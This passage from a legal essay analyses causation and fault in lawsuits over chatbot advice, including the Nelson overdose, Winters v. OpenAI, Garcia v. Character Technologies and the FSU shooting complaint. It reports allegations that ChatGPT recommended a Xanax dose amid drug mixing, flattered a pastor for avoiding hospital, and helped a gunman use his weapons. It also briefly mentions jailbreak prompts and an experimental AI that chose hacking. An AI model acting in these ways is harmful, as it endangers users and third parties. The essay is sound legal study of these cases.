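| Any two of the three substances would have killed him | Not under the but-for test, but probably yes under *Major* |
| Alcohol and kratom would have killed him, and Xanax was too small a dose to matter | No |

In *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar death. Joshua Banka had taken heroin, oxycodone and two benzodiazepines, including alprazolam (Xanax). Neither medical expert could say that he would have lived without the heroin, although one thought his death would have been much less likely. The court held that contributing to a fatal mixture was not enough to convict the heroin dealer of the more serious offence of causing a death. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt,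 but in a civil case, testimony that a death would have been much less likely without the drug might well be enough.

Even if Xanax is proven to have contributed to the harm, it would still be unclear whether the advice led Nelson to take it. The reports differ on who brought up the drug. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports that Nelson asked whether Xanax could help with the nausea, while Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports the parents' allegation that ChatGPT suggested it unprompted. The recommendation could have been decisive if Nelson asked because he was unsure, but it may have changed nothing if he already had the pills out and was about to take them.

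A court would need to know at least the following before it could decide but-for cause:

- how much Xanax he took, from blood levels and a count of the remaining pills, and whether he took any before the recommendation;
- how much alcohol he drank, when he drank it and whether he mentioned it to ChatGPT;
- how much kratom he took, and how much tolerance he had to each substance;
- when his breathing began to fail, and whether an ambulance could still have saved him when he reported his symptoms;
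- whether he would have taken Xanax without any advice.

Suppose he took 2 mg, at least four times what ChatGPT recommended. If he would have taken no Xanax without the recommendation, the recommendation was still a but-for cause of his taking 2 mg. OpenAI could say that the recommended amount would have been harmless and that he chose the fatal one, but its better argument in that case would be about proximate cause.

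The timing matters most for the claim that ChatGPT should have told him to get help. That claim could succeed even if he had taken the Xanax on his own initiative, provided he would have called for help and it would have arrived in time.

Nelson's past behaviour could support either side. Futurism's *Trip Sitter* describes an earlier emergency in which a friend told ChatGPT that Nelson had taken 185 Xanax tablets. ChatGPT first described the situation as life-threatening but backed away from this in later responses. Nelson survived what turned out to be a reaction to kratom and Xanax together, and he later combined them again. OpenAI could argue from this that another warning would have made no difference. His parents can respond that he often asked whether a combination was safe, which suggests that he cared about the answer. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that his mother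 had taken him to a clinic the day before he died and that they had a plan for further treatment.

The warning in the final conversation is weak evidence that he ignored warnings. ChatGPT first described a general danger and then recommended a specific dose for his complaint, and a reader could easily take the recommendation as an exception to the warning. He may have been following the most recent and most detailed advice he had.

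CBS News reported that OpenAI called the death "a heartbreaking situation". According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs*, the company also said that it has strengthened its safeguards and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. These statements do not establish whether Nelson would have lived with different advice.

### Delayed care and the loss of a chance

Advice can also cause harm by keeping someone away from a doctor. Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026) is the complaint of Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor who nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. He became dizzy at home on 4 June 2025 and again while preaching on 8 June, when paramedics found him stable. He alleges that over the following weeks ChatGPT diagnosed a nervous system disorder, encouraged him to stay in his recliner and dissuaded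 him from going to hospital. He had the embolism on 13 July.

Winters followed ChatGPT's advice while rejecting other people's. When he told it that members of his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it praised his choice as "incredibly brave". He trusted ChatGPT more than he trusted them, so a warning from it might have succeeded where theirs failed. OpenAI could argue that he would have ignored ChatGPT's warning as he ignored theirs, but that is probably the weaker inference. He also challenged ChatGPT to explain why he should not go, which suggests that he had not made up his mind. However, he had been frustrated with doctors since 2022 and may have been reluctant to see another.

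The complaint gives two accounts of how the advice injured Winters, and they are hard to reconcile. The first is that weeks of immobility produced the clots, as his doctors concluded. But he was already mostly confined to the recliner because he felt faint when he moved, so he might have stayed there without the advice. The second is that the advice delayed his care, and that a doctor could have found the problem in June. The hospital doctors thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. That would strengthen the delayed-care claim but weaken the immobility claim, because some of the clots would have formed before ChatGPT recommended the recliner.

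Proving that a professional would have recognised the danger does not prove causation either. In *Doull*, a nurse practitioner saw a patient three times for shortness of breath and failed to diagnose a pulmonary embolism. The jury found her negligent but found that her negligence had not caused the patient's later illness or death. A defence expert had testified that the clots were already long-standing and that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome. OpenAI will probably look for similar evidence, and it will point out that the paramedics did not take Winters to hospital on 8 June.

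Suppose that Winters would have had a 70% chance of going to a doctor if ChatGPT had recommended it, that the doctor would then have had a 60% chance of finding clots, and that treatment would have had an 80% chance of preventing the July embolism. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. On these invented figures, he would probably have had the embolism anyway, so he would recover nothing under the ordinary rule.

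Some states soften this result in medical cases by compensating the patient for a lost chance. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts court considered a doctor's failure to diagnose stomach cancer in a man who had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time. The jury valued the full loss at $875,000 and awarded 37.5% of it, or $328,125, for the lost chance. The court limited this approach to medical malpractice, so even in Massachusetts someone suing over a chatbot would have to persuade a court to extend it.

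Winters has sued in California, where appeal courts have refused to compensate people for a lost chance of 50% or less. Florida, where he lives, has refused too. He will probably need evidence that prompt care would more likely than not have spared him the embolism. *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (MDLinx, 2026) quotes OpenAI's public reply that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. This reply concerns whether he should have trusted the advice and doesn't address whether prompt care would have prevented the embolism.

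## Proximate cause and the user's intervening acts

Even if the wrong jacking point was a factual cause of the car owner's injury, the claim can fail on proximate cause. When a user has followed only part of the advice, the dispute is usually about where the user departed from it. The company will argue that the owner is responsible for the injury because they reached under an unsupported car.

### Foreseeability and scope of risk

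American courts use two main tests for proximate cause. Under the foreseeability test, a company is liable only for the general kind of harm that a reasonable person in its position could have expected. Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts uses a scope-of-risk test, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

The Restatement illustrates this with a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless because the child might shoot somebody, not because the gun was heavy, so the broken toe is outside the risk. Yet anyone could foresee that a child might drop a heavy object, so a court that applied the foreseeability test loosely might hold the hunter liable. According to the Restatement, the two tests usually agree when courts apply them properly. Section 34 extends the scope-of-risk test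 to cases where another person's act or a force of nature also helped cause the harm.

In the car case, the result depends on how the court describes the risk. The company would say a wrong jacking point risks a bent sill, or a car that drops a few centimetres onto its stands. The owner would say it risks a car falling on somebody. The owner's description looks much better when we consider why a careful company would check jacking points at all. The chatbot's answer also supports it, because the instruction to use stands before reaching underneath makes sense only if the car might fall on a person. That instruction is good evidence that the owner was careless, but it is also evidence that the company could expect this kind of injury.

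### When an intervening act is a superseding cause

California retains a separate defence of superseding cause. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction, the defendant must prove all of the following:

- a third party acted after the defendant did;
- a reasonable person would consider the third party's act a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation;
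- the defendant did not know, and had no reason to expect, that the third party would act negligently or wrongfully;
- the act led to a different kind of harm from the kind that the defendant's conduct could reasonably have been expected to cause.

This defence is hard to establish, mainly because its last element requires the company to show that the harm was surprising as well as the behaviour. In *Chanda v. Federal Home Loans Corp.* (2013), a California appeal court added that only "the general character of the event or harm" has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. A crushed hand is one of the most foreseeable injuries when a car falls off a jack.

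The instruction also covers only third parties. The friend who added a weekly fast to the diet plan in the mock-jury experiment would qualify, but the car owner is the claimant, and Californian courts normally treat a claimant's own carelessness as comparative fault. A company that wanted the owner's departure from the advice to end the case entirely would have to persuade the judge to go beyond the standard wording. The instruction fits much more easily when a user partially follows advice and hurts somebody else, for example if the car had fallen on a neighbour.

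The court decisions quoted by the Judicial Council of California still help decide what counts as extraordinary. In *Martinez v. Vintage Petroleum* (1998), the court held that the first wrongdoer remains liable if the response was negligent but normal, but not if it was extraordinarily negligent. In *Pedeferri v. Seidner Enterprises* (2013), the court went further and held that the first wrongdoer may remain liable even for harm involving recklessness, if the recklessness was a normal response to the situation the wrongdoer created.

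In *Campodonico v. State Auto Parks* (1970), the court noted that "extraordinary" can describe conduct that nobody could predict or conduct that an ordinary person would never engage in, and held that only the first meaning is correct. This distinction matters for chatbots. Suppose that 50,000 people a year ask a chatbot where to put a jack, and 2% of them then work under the car without stands. No competent mechanic would do that, but the company should expect a thousand people to do it every year.

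The company can reasonably reply that almost anything becomes predictable in this sense when a product has a billion users. If an act that one user in ten million will commit counts as foreseeable, nothing would ever be a superseding cause. Courts are unlikely to go that far, because they ask what a reasonable company would take into account, and no company can design for every eccentric. The reply is much weaker if the company's records contain hundreds of conversations in which users mention having no stands.

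### Product misuse

If the owner sues over a defective product, the company can raise misuse as a defense. *California Product Liability Resources*, from CLM, a claims professionals' association, reproduces the standard jury instruction, CACI 1245. The company must prove that someone misused or modified the product after it left the company's possession, and that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and should count as the sole cause of the harm.

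Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the claimant must first produce evidence of an injury during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use of the product. The company must then prove that misuse caused the injury. Less extreme misuse can still reduce the award, because *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* allows the jury to consider misuse as comparative fault if it was a substantial factor in the injury.

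It is unclear what counts as misusing a chatbot. The car owner used it as intended, to ask a question, and then ignored part of the answer. A user who tricks a model into dropping its safeguards is a more natural case of misuse, though a company could argue that the answer is part of the product and that following half of it is like running a saw with the guard removed. The "sole cause" requirement is another obstacle, because a jury that has already found the wrong jacking point to be a factual cause will struggle to call the missing stands the only cause that matters.

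### Which departures are foreseeable

Developers can reasonably be expected to foresee that users will follow advice only partially, since people in advice experiments typically move only about a third of the way towards a number they are given. The question is whether the user's particular departure from the advice was foreseeable. The table lists the six invented examples from most to least foreseeable. The order rests on judgment, because nobody seems to have measured how often users depart from chatbot advice in each way.

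| Departure | Why a developer might expect it | What could make it extraordinary |
|---|---|---|
| The car owner leaves out the stands | People skip steps that need equipment they do not own | The owner has stands in place and removes them for a bet |
| The hiker ignores the warning about the river | Turning back is costly, and the river may look shallow | The river has burst its banks and a ranger has closed the crossing |
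| The patient waits until the fifth day | People often put off seeing a doctor | The patient stays at home after collapsing twice |
| The traveller adds an allergy pill | Many travellers carry allergy pills | The traveller adds a sedative meant for horses |
| The gardener mixes 1:10 instead of 1:50 | People assume that a stronger mix works better | The gardener sprays undiluted concentrate inside a closed tent |
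| The homeowner uses light-switch instructions on the cooker circuit | Both jobs involve household wiring | The homeowner opens the electricity company's supply cabinet in the street |

In most of the right-hand column, the user either knows of a specific and serious danger and goes ahead anyway, or departs so far from the advice that the answer hardly guides what they do. A user who merely fails to follow instructions does neither. Two of the entries also depend on how large the departure is. Any developer would expect some gardeners to mix the weedkiller at 1:40, and it is hard to say at what strength between that and pure concentrate the behaviour becomes extraordinary.

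A departure from the advice can move up the table if something the user said made it more foreseeable. If the owner had written "I haven't got any stands, but I'll be quick", the company could not plausibly claim it had no reason to expect what followed. The same would apply if the traveller had mentioned hay fever.

Under the fourth element of the Californian instruction, an extraordinary departure from the advice does not by itself break the chain of causation. An owner who removes the stands for a bet does something no developer would predict, but the injury is still the kind caused by a car falling from a badly placed jack. The scope-of-risk test probably leads to the same result, and the court would then account for the owner's fault by reducing the damages.

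### The English scope-of-duty approach

English law has a more developed way of handling advice that was only one input to a decision, which the House of Lords set out in *SAAMCO* (1996). Valuers had overstated the value of properties, lenders relied on the valuations, and the property market then collapsed. The lenders would not have lent if the valuations had been correct, so the errors were a but-for cause of their entire loss. The court nevertheless held the valuers liable only for the part of the loss that came from the valuations being wrong.

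The method is to ask how much the claimant would have lost if the information had been true. Suppose a valuer puts a property at £10 million when it is worth £7 million. A bank lends £8 million on it, the borrower defaults, and after a fall in the market the property sells for £4 million. The bank has lost £4 million. If the property had been worth £10 million, the same £3 million fall would have left it worth £7 million, and the bank would have lost £1 million. The valuer is liable for the difference of £3 million.

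Lord Hoffmann explained the principle with a mountaineer who asks a doctor about a doubtful knee. The doctor carelessly says the knee is fit, so the mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have cancelled, where an avalanche or another ordinary danger of mountaineering injures him. The doctor is not liable, because the injury would have happened even if the knee had been sound.

The UK Supreme Court restated the law in two judgments in 2021. In *Meadows v Khan*, a woman had asked her doctor whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and the doctor wrongly led her to believe she did not. Her son was born with haemophilia and autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the haemophilia, so the error was a but-for cause of all the costs of raising a disabled child. The court awarded the £1.4 million related to haemophilia and refused the rest of the £9 million,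 because the purpose of the consultation had been to find out about haemophilia.

In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton*, auditors wrongly told a building society that it could use a particular accounting treatment for its interest-rate swaps, contracts that protect a lender against changes in interest rates. When the error came to light, the society had to close the swaps early at a heavy loss. The court held that the loss fell within the auditors' duty because the society had wanted to know whether that treatment would let it run this kind of business. The award was still halved because the society's managers had pursued the strategy too ambitiously.

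In the two judgments, the court made the purpose of the advice the main question. It treated the *SAAMCO* counterfactual as a cross-check and gave less weight to an older distinction between people who supply information and people who advise on the whole decision. Courts consider intervening acts and the claimant's own fault after deciding what risks the duty covered.

Suppose a hiker asks a chatbot only how long a route is. The chatbot answers 8 km, but the route is 18 km. The hiker chooses the route because a friend praised the views, though they would not have attempted 18 km.

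If the hiker slips on wet rock in the first kilometre, the wrong distance is a but-for cause of the broken ankle. But the injury is outside the scope of the duty, because the same slip would have happened on a route that really was 8 km long. If the hiker falls after dark while still walking because of the extra 10 km, the injury is within the scope. The friend's recommendation doesn't change either result, provided the hiker relied on the stated distance when deciding to set out.

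The approach is harder to apply when the user's request is vague. A valuer has a letter of instruction, but a conversation with a chatbot may begin with a question about the length of a route and end with a plan for the whole day. Advice on the route, starting time and equipment serves a wider purpose than information about a distance. The user's exact words therefore matter, as does any shift by the model from answering a question to recommending a course of action. It is also uncertain whether an English court would find that a developer owes such a duty to members of the public who use a free chatbot.

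An American court would probably reach the same results in the hiker's case through the scope-of-risk test. The English method has the advantage of giving the court a definite scenario to imagine, in which the model's statement was true. The but-for test uses a different scenario, in which the model gives the correct answer and the hiker stays at home.

### Suicide

Courts have traditionally been much more willing to relieve the first wrongdoer of liability when the intervening act was deliberate. Many American courts treat suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions where the defendant's conduct left the person unable to control their actions, or where a party such as a jailer or hospital had a duty to prevent the suicide.

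The English case of *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999) illustrates the second exception. The police knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk but carelessly left the hatch in his cell door open, and he killed himself. They argued that he was of sound mind and that his deliberate choice broke the causal connection. The House of Lords rejected this argument because a duty to guard against a deliberate act would be worthless if the act itself ended liability. It halved the damages to reflect the prisoner's share of responsibility.

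The reasoning depends on such a duty existing, and a chatbot company does not have custody of anyone, as the police had of the prisoner. Two older Californian cases suggest that the nature of the communication may also matter. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to catch up with a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Teenagers racing to reach him forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving was a foreseeable response to the contest. But in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeal court rejected a claim by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The songs were years old and addressed nobody in particular, whereas the disc jockey had been urging listeners on in real time.

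A chatbot is more like the disc jockey than the record because it replies to one person, takes account of what that person has just written, and may continue for hours. However, the radio station encouraged everyone to do the same dangerous thing, while a chatbot company will say it never intended such a message.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on this subject came in May 2025, when a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's claims over the death of her 14-year-old son. He had become attached to a character on Character.AI, a companion chatbot, and killed himself. At that stage a court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling decided only that the claims were legally possible.

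The court dealt with foreseeability mainly as part of duty. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, it held that the defendants owed a duty because they had released a chatbot whose dangers they could foresee and control. The court relied on allegations that they knew of the dangers, and Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes its remark that the complaint was "replete" with such allegations. On failure to warn, the court accepted the mother's statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about its dangers. This theory of causation is useful for a parent because it does not depend on whether the child would have obeyed a warning.

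Goldman, a law professor who strongly criticises the decision, asks how a warning in the app would have reached the mother if her son was the only one using it. This is a good objection, though a company could warn parents in other ways. A jury would have needed evidence about where the warning would have appeared and what she would have done after seeing it.

The court also let Garcia argue that Google, which had helped develop the underlying technology, was liable as a component maker. She alleged that building the language model into the app had made the app defective and caused her son's death. If this theory succeeds elsewhere, a developer could be liable for a flaw that appears only in another company's product.

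Another part of the ruling could make product claims over bad advice harder. The court treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Advice that gives the wrong jacking point looks more like an expression. The car owner would have to trace the injury to a design feature, such as the system's failure to ask what car it was, and show that this feature led to the wrong answer. Goldman thinks the distinction fails because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing its content. That criticism seems right in the car case, since the failure to ask matters only because of what the chatbot then said.

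No higher court considered the ruling. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026) records that the parties reported on 7 January 2026 that they had settled. No jury therefore decided whether the boy's own act was a superseding cause.

### The Florida State University shooting

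A second Florida case concerns harm to someone who never used the chatbot. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, including Tiru Chabba. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

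In *Complaint*, Joshi (2026) alleges that Ikner discussed his plans with ChatGPT over several months. ChatGPT allegedly identified his guns from photographs, explained how to use them and gave him further help on the day. She says that any thinking human would have concluded from these conversations that he was about to hurt people. She mainly argues that ChatGPT should have refused to take part and that OpenAI should have had a system to alert someone who could call the police.

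Some of the advice described in the complaint may have made no difference. The complaint alleges that Ikner first tried to use a shotgun, relying on ChatGPT's instructions, but it did not fire, and that he then fetched a handgun from his car and used that instead. On this account, the shotgun instructions did not produce the fatal shot, so Joshi would have to rely on the handgun advice, the help with planning or the failure to raise the alarm.

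OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could have found in public sources, and that it did not encourage illegal activity (Fortune, 2026). The first claim is mostly an argument about but-for cause. In September 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi's side answered in October that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

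If the case reaches a jury, Florida's rule on intervening causes looks favourable to Joshi. Under the standard instruction, as reproduced by the legal-forms site FormsWorkflow (2013), a defendant whose conduct contributed substantially to the injury can be liable despite an intervening act if that act was reasonably foreseeable, or if the injury was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the defendant's conduct. Much will depend on how specific the foresight has to be. OpenAI could certainly foresee that some users would plan violence. Whether it could foresee that this user would do so depends on what he wrote and whether any person or automated system was in a position to notice.

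### Built-in risk and the determined user

The two sides in such cases disagree about whose act should count as the source of the danger. Claimants say the risk was built into the product. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quotes Adam Raine's parents, who called their son's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". A company that has released a product that tends to encourage or assist people in crisis can hardly describe what those people do next as an outside event.

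Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, another person's act, even a crime, does not relieve a negligent defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), where a doctor had allegedly failed to recognise that a child's injuries came from abuse and sent her home, where she was abused again. The further abuse was the hazard that a proper diagnosis would have prevented.

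Companies reply that determined users can get what they want from any general-purpose tool. They can cite section 448 of the same Restatement, under which a deliberate crime is a superseding cause unless the defendant should have realised that somebody was likely to take the opportunity to commit it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) adopts this rule for intentional and criminal acts. It quotes a 1979 decision that requires "a particular and foreseeable hazard" to a foreseeable class of victims, so a general awareness that some people commit crimes would not be enough.

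The two sections are easier to reconcile than the parties' arguments suggest, because each fits a different kind of flaw. If the alleged flaw is a failure to refuse, to stop or to raise the alarm, the user's deliberate act is the danger the safeguard was meant to prevent, and section 449 applies. If the flaw is a factual error, a deliberate act will usually be outside the risk that accurate advice is meant to prevent. For example, that risk does not include a car owner who learns the wrong jacking point from a chatbot and uses it to drop the car on someone deliberately.

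How hard the user had to work to get the help also matters. The argument for a superseding cause is strongest when someone spends days devising prompts to defeat a model's safeguards, as in Henderson and colleagues' bullying example. It is much weaker when the model gave the same help in reply to a plain question. But a company that knows a particular trick works and leaves it available will find it hard to argue that its next use was unforeseeable.

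The standard jury instruction on crimes may not apply to product claims. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), somebody threw concrete at a truck and killed the driver, whose family blamed the design of the windscreen. The appeal court held that the instruction was wrong for that claim because the attacker had not exploited any defect. A user who gets help with a crime from a badly guarded chatbot is exploiting its design, so the chatbot's maker would have a better argument for the instruction than the truck's maker did.

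### California's ban on the autonomy defence

A company might also argue that the model itself was the intervening actor. Its engineers never wrote the wrong jacking point, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that the model would. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, warn that the autonomy of AI systems can shield the people behind them by obscuring the foresight and intent on which liability usually depends. The system cannot be sued, and each person involved can say that the system made the decisive choice.

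Assembly Bill 316, which added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code, forbids this argument but still allows evidence that the harm was unforeseeable.

A company may not use the defence that "the model did this by itself", but it presumably may argue that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed the answer. The two defences may be difficult to tell apart, because the same engineer could give the same evidence for both. They differ in the conclusion the company asks the court to draw. The company may use the evidence to show that it took reasonable care, but not to argue that the model's act replaced its own as the cause.

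The bill probably matters less for advice than for AI agents that act without supervision. In Mukherjee and Chang's market-research example, a system sends out other programs that copy protected material without being told to, and no human takes the last step. When a chatbot gives advice, the user takes that step, and the bill does not stop the company from blaming the user. It also does not help Joshi, whose case is in Florida.

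### How lay people choose the cause

Juries decide many of these questions, and ordinary ideas about who really caused something may influence them. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments on these ideas with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a short story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants then rated how far the person and the AI system had each caused the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the two ratings need not add up to 100.

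In the first experiment, a user told an AI system to make money and the system decided to do it by hacking. The 50 participants rated the AI at 80 and the user at 42. The second experiment varied how much the user had specified. When the user told the system to hack the accounts, participants rated the user higher than the AI, at 82 to 62.

The third experiment is the closest to an advice case, because the AI gave the instruction and the human carried it out. When the AI specified the hacking, participants rated the human at about 83 and the AI at about 57. When the AI said only to make money and the human chose to hack, the ratings were 92 for the human and 25 for the AI.

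| What the AI told the human to do | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 83 | 57 |
| Make money | 92 | 25 |

In the first of these stories, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, even though they apparently regarded both as but-for causes. Their estimates of how likely the hacking would have been without the human and without the AI did not differ detectably. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer than AI systems to refuse an instruction.

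This is encouraging for developers because it suggests that jurors may focus on the user who carried out the advice, especially if the user chose the dangerous part. A homeowner who applies light-switch instructions to a cooker is somewhat like the human who received only a general goal. An owner who puts the jack exactly where the chatbot said is more like the human who received full instructions, and the AI's rating was more than twice as high in that case.

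The fourth experiment added a developer who had either ignored a test showing that the system could attack banks or never run the test. Participants gave the developer high causal ratings in both versions and lowered their ratings of the user, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. The third experiment had no developer in the story, so its figures may overstate how much a jury would hold against a user when the developer is the defendant. This is only a guess, because in the fourth experiment the human gave the instruction and the AI did the hacking.

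The bank-hacking story is also a poor model for the car owner's crushed hand. Everyone in the story who chose to hack knew that it was wrong, and the victims were strangers. The car owner did not know that the jacking point was incorrect, had asked the chatbot because it seemed likely to give the right answer, and was the person who got hurt. That ignorance should make the owner seem less of a cause, but irritation at someone who ignored a plain instruction about stands could offset sympathy for the injury. The participants also rated the stories alone, without a judge's instructions or discussion with other jurors.

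## How fault is divided between user and developer

Suppose the car owner proves that the wrong jacking point helped cause the injury, and the court decides that the missing axle stands do not relieve the company of liability. Both sides are then at fault, and a jury assigns each a percentage. How much money the owner's percentage costs them depends on the state.

### From percentages to money

Under pure comparative fault, the court reduces the award by the claimant's percentage of fault, however large. California has used this rule since *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975). Most states add a cut-off. Tennessee has a 50% bar, under which a claimant with half the fault or more recovers nothing. New Jersey has a 51% bar, which excludes only claimants with more than half the fault. A few states, including Maryland, keep contributory negligence, so any fault by the claimant defeats the claim.

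On a $100,000 loss, the owner would recover these amounts:

| Rule | Owner 40% at fault | Owner 50% at fault | Owner 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $60,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| 51% bar | $60,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 50% bar | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Raising the owner's share of fault from 50% to 55% costs the owner $5,000 in California and $50,000 in New Jersey, which bars recovery by anyone more than 50% at fault. In a state with such a bar, the company therefore has a strong reason to look for other ways the owner departed from the advice. If the missing stands put the owner's share at 48%, evidence that the owner also forgot the handbrake could push it past 50% and end the claim.

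Claimants and companies may also disagree about which state's rule applies. Scott Winters, the pastor who nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, has sued in California but lives in Florida, which in 2023 replaced pure comparative fault with a 51% bar for most negligence claims.

### When more than one company is at fault

The developer and the deployer may be different firms, and one of them may be unable to pay. Suppose a jury assigns 40% of the fault for a $100,000 loss to the owner, 40% to the deployer and 20% to the developer, and the deployer is bankrupt. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the owner gets $20,000 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the owner can collect the full $60,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover the deployer's share.

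Some courts divide the unpaid share among everyone else at fault. The owner and the developer would bear the deployer's $40,000 in proportion to their fault, two to one, so the developer would pay $33,333 in total. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Ambriz v. Kress*, a 1983 California decision that split a bankrupt defendant's share in the same ratio between an injured driver and a solvent defendant.

California now holds defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as hospital bills, but each pays for non-economic losses, such as pain or the loss of a child's company, only in proportion to its own fault. In a suit over a death, where much of the loss is non-economic, a company can therefore save money by persuading the jury that other people were also at fault, even people nobody has sued.

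A Colorado law specific to AI takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the law divides responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies only to claims under state antidiscrimination law about consequential decisions that an automated system materially influenced, such as a rejected job application. The car owner could not use it, because the claim concerns a physical injury. The law also divides responsibility among companies, whereas the main dispute in the owner's case is between a company and the person it advised.

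### How a jury chooses the percentage

Section 8 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* gives two factors for dividing responsibility for a harm. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including their awareness of the risk or indifference to it, and any intent to cause the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The section gives no formula for combining them.

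Users who depart from a model's advice are more at fault if they knew of the danger. The hiker who waded a river after reading a warning about it should bear a much larger share of the fault than the traveller who took an allergy pill with a sleeping remedy and may never have heard that the two could interact, even if each departure was equally necessary to the harm. Likewise, a developer that has read hundreds of complaints about its jacking advice is more at fault than one that has received none.

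A party's degree of carelessness may not match its contribution to the harm. In a footnote to *Ostrowski v. Azzara* (1988), the Supreme Court of New Jersey observed that a heart surgeon's small lapse may be catastrophic, while a patient's serious carelessness may hardly affect the outcome. The court still accepted percentages of fault as a rough guide for juries. Likewise, a careful developer's model may give one wrong number that does nearly all the damage, while a reckless user may ignore five precautions that would have made little difference.

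### Patients who partially follow medical advice

Patients often follow only some of a doctor's advice, and courts have dealt with the consequences for decades. *Ostrowski* is one of the most useful decisions. Eleanor Ostrowski, a heavy smoker with diabetes, saw a podiatrist, Lynn Azzara, about a sore toe in May 1983. Tests showed high blood sugar and poor circulation. They discussed a visit to Ostrowski's own doctor, though they later disagreed about whether Azzara had insisted on it. Ostrowski did not see her doctor, but according to Azzara, she returned and said that she had.

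Azzara removed the toenail. The wound did not heal properly, and Ostrowski, who kept smoking against advice, needed three bypass operations to save her leg. The jury found both women at fault and put Ostrowski at 51%, so she recovered nothing. The Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial because the instructions had allowed the jury to mix up conduct from three different periods.

| When the conduct occurred | What Ostrowski did | Legal effect in New Jersey | A possible equivalent with a chatbot |
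|---|---|---|---|
| Before she became a patient | Smoked and neglected her diet | Not fault, though it may show how much harm would have happened anyway | A user already has a weak heart after years of smoking |
| Before or alongside the doctor's mistake | Did not see her own doctor before the procedure | Comparative fault if it contributed to the injury, and it can bar the claim | A user falsely tells the chatbot that a doctor has approved a dose |
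| After the mistake | Went on smoking | Reduces damages for harm she could have avoided, but is not a bar in itself | A user with a crushed hand refuses a safe operation |

Under the rule of avoidable consequences, also called failure to mitigate, people cannot recover damages for harm that they could have avoided by taking ordinary care after the wrong. According to New Jersey Courts' *Charge 8.11B*, a model jury instruction, an injured person need not risk their life or undergo great pain to limit the damage, but refusing a safe operation that offers a reasonable prospect of recovery may be unreasonable.

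The doctor has to prove that the patient's later conduct made the injury worse, and by how much. In *Ostrowski*, witnesses said that smoking could worsen vascular disease by as much as 50%, but no expert connected the patient's smoking during the few weeks at issue with her need for surgery. The court told the trial judge to examine this evidence carefully before letting another jury consider it. An AI company should have to meet the same burden of proof. Evidence that people who skip safety steps have more accidents does not show that skipping a step caused a particular accident.

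Other courts have been less generous to patients. In *Shinholster v. Annapolis Hospital* (2004), a woman who had not been taking her blood pressure medicine regularly died of a stroke after emergency doctors failed to act on earlier warning signs. Michigan's Supreme Court held that a jury could count her neglect before treatment as fault if it was a proximate cause of her death. New Jersey courts would have treated the same neglect as part of her condition on arrival.

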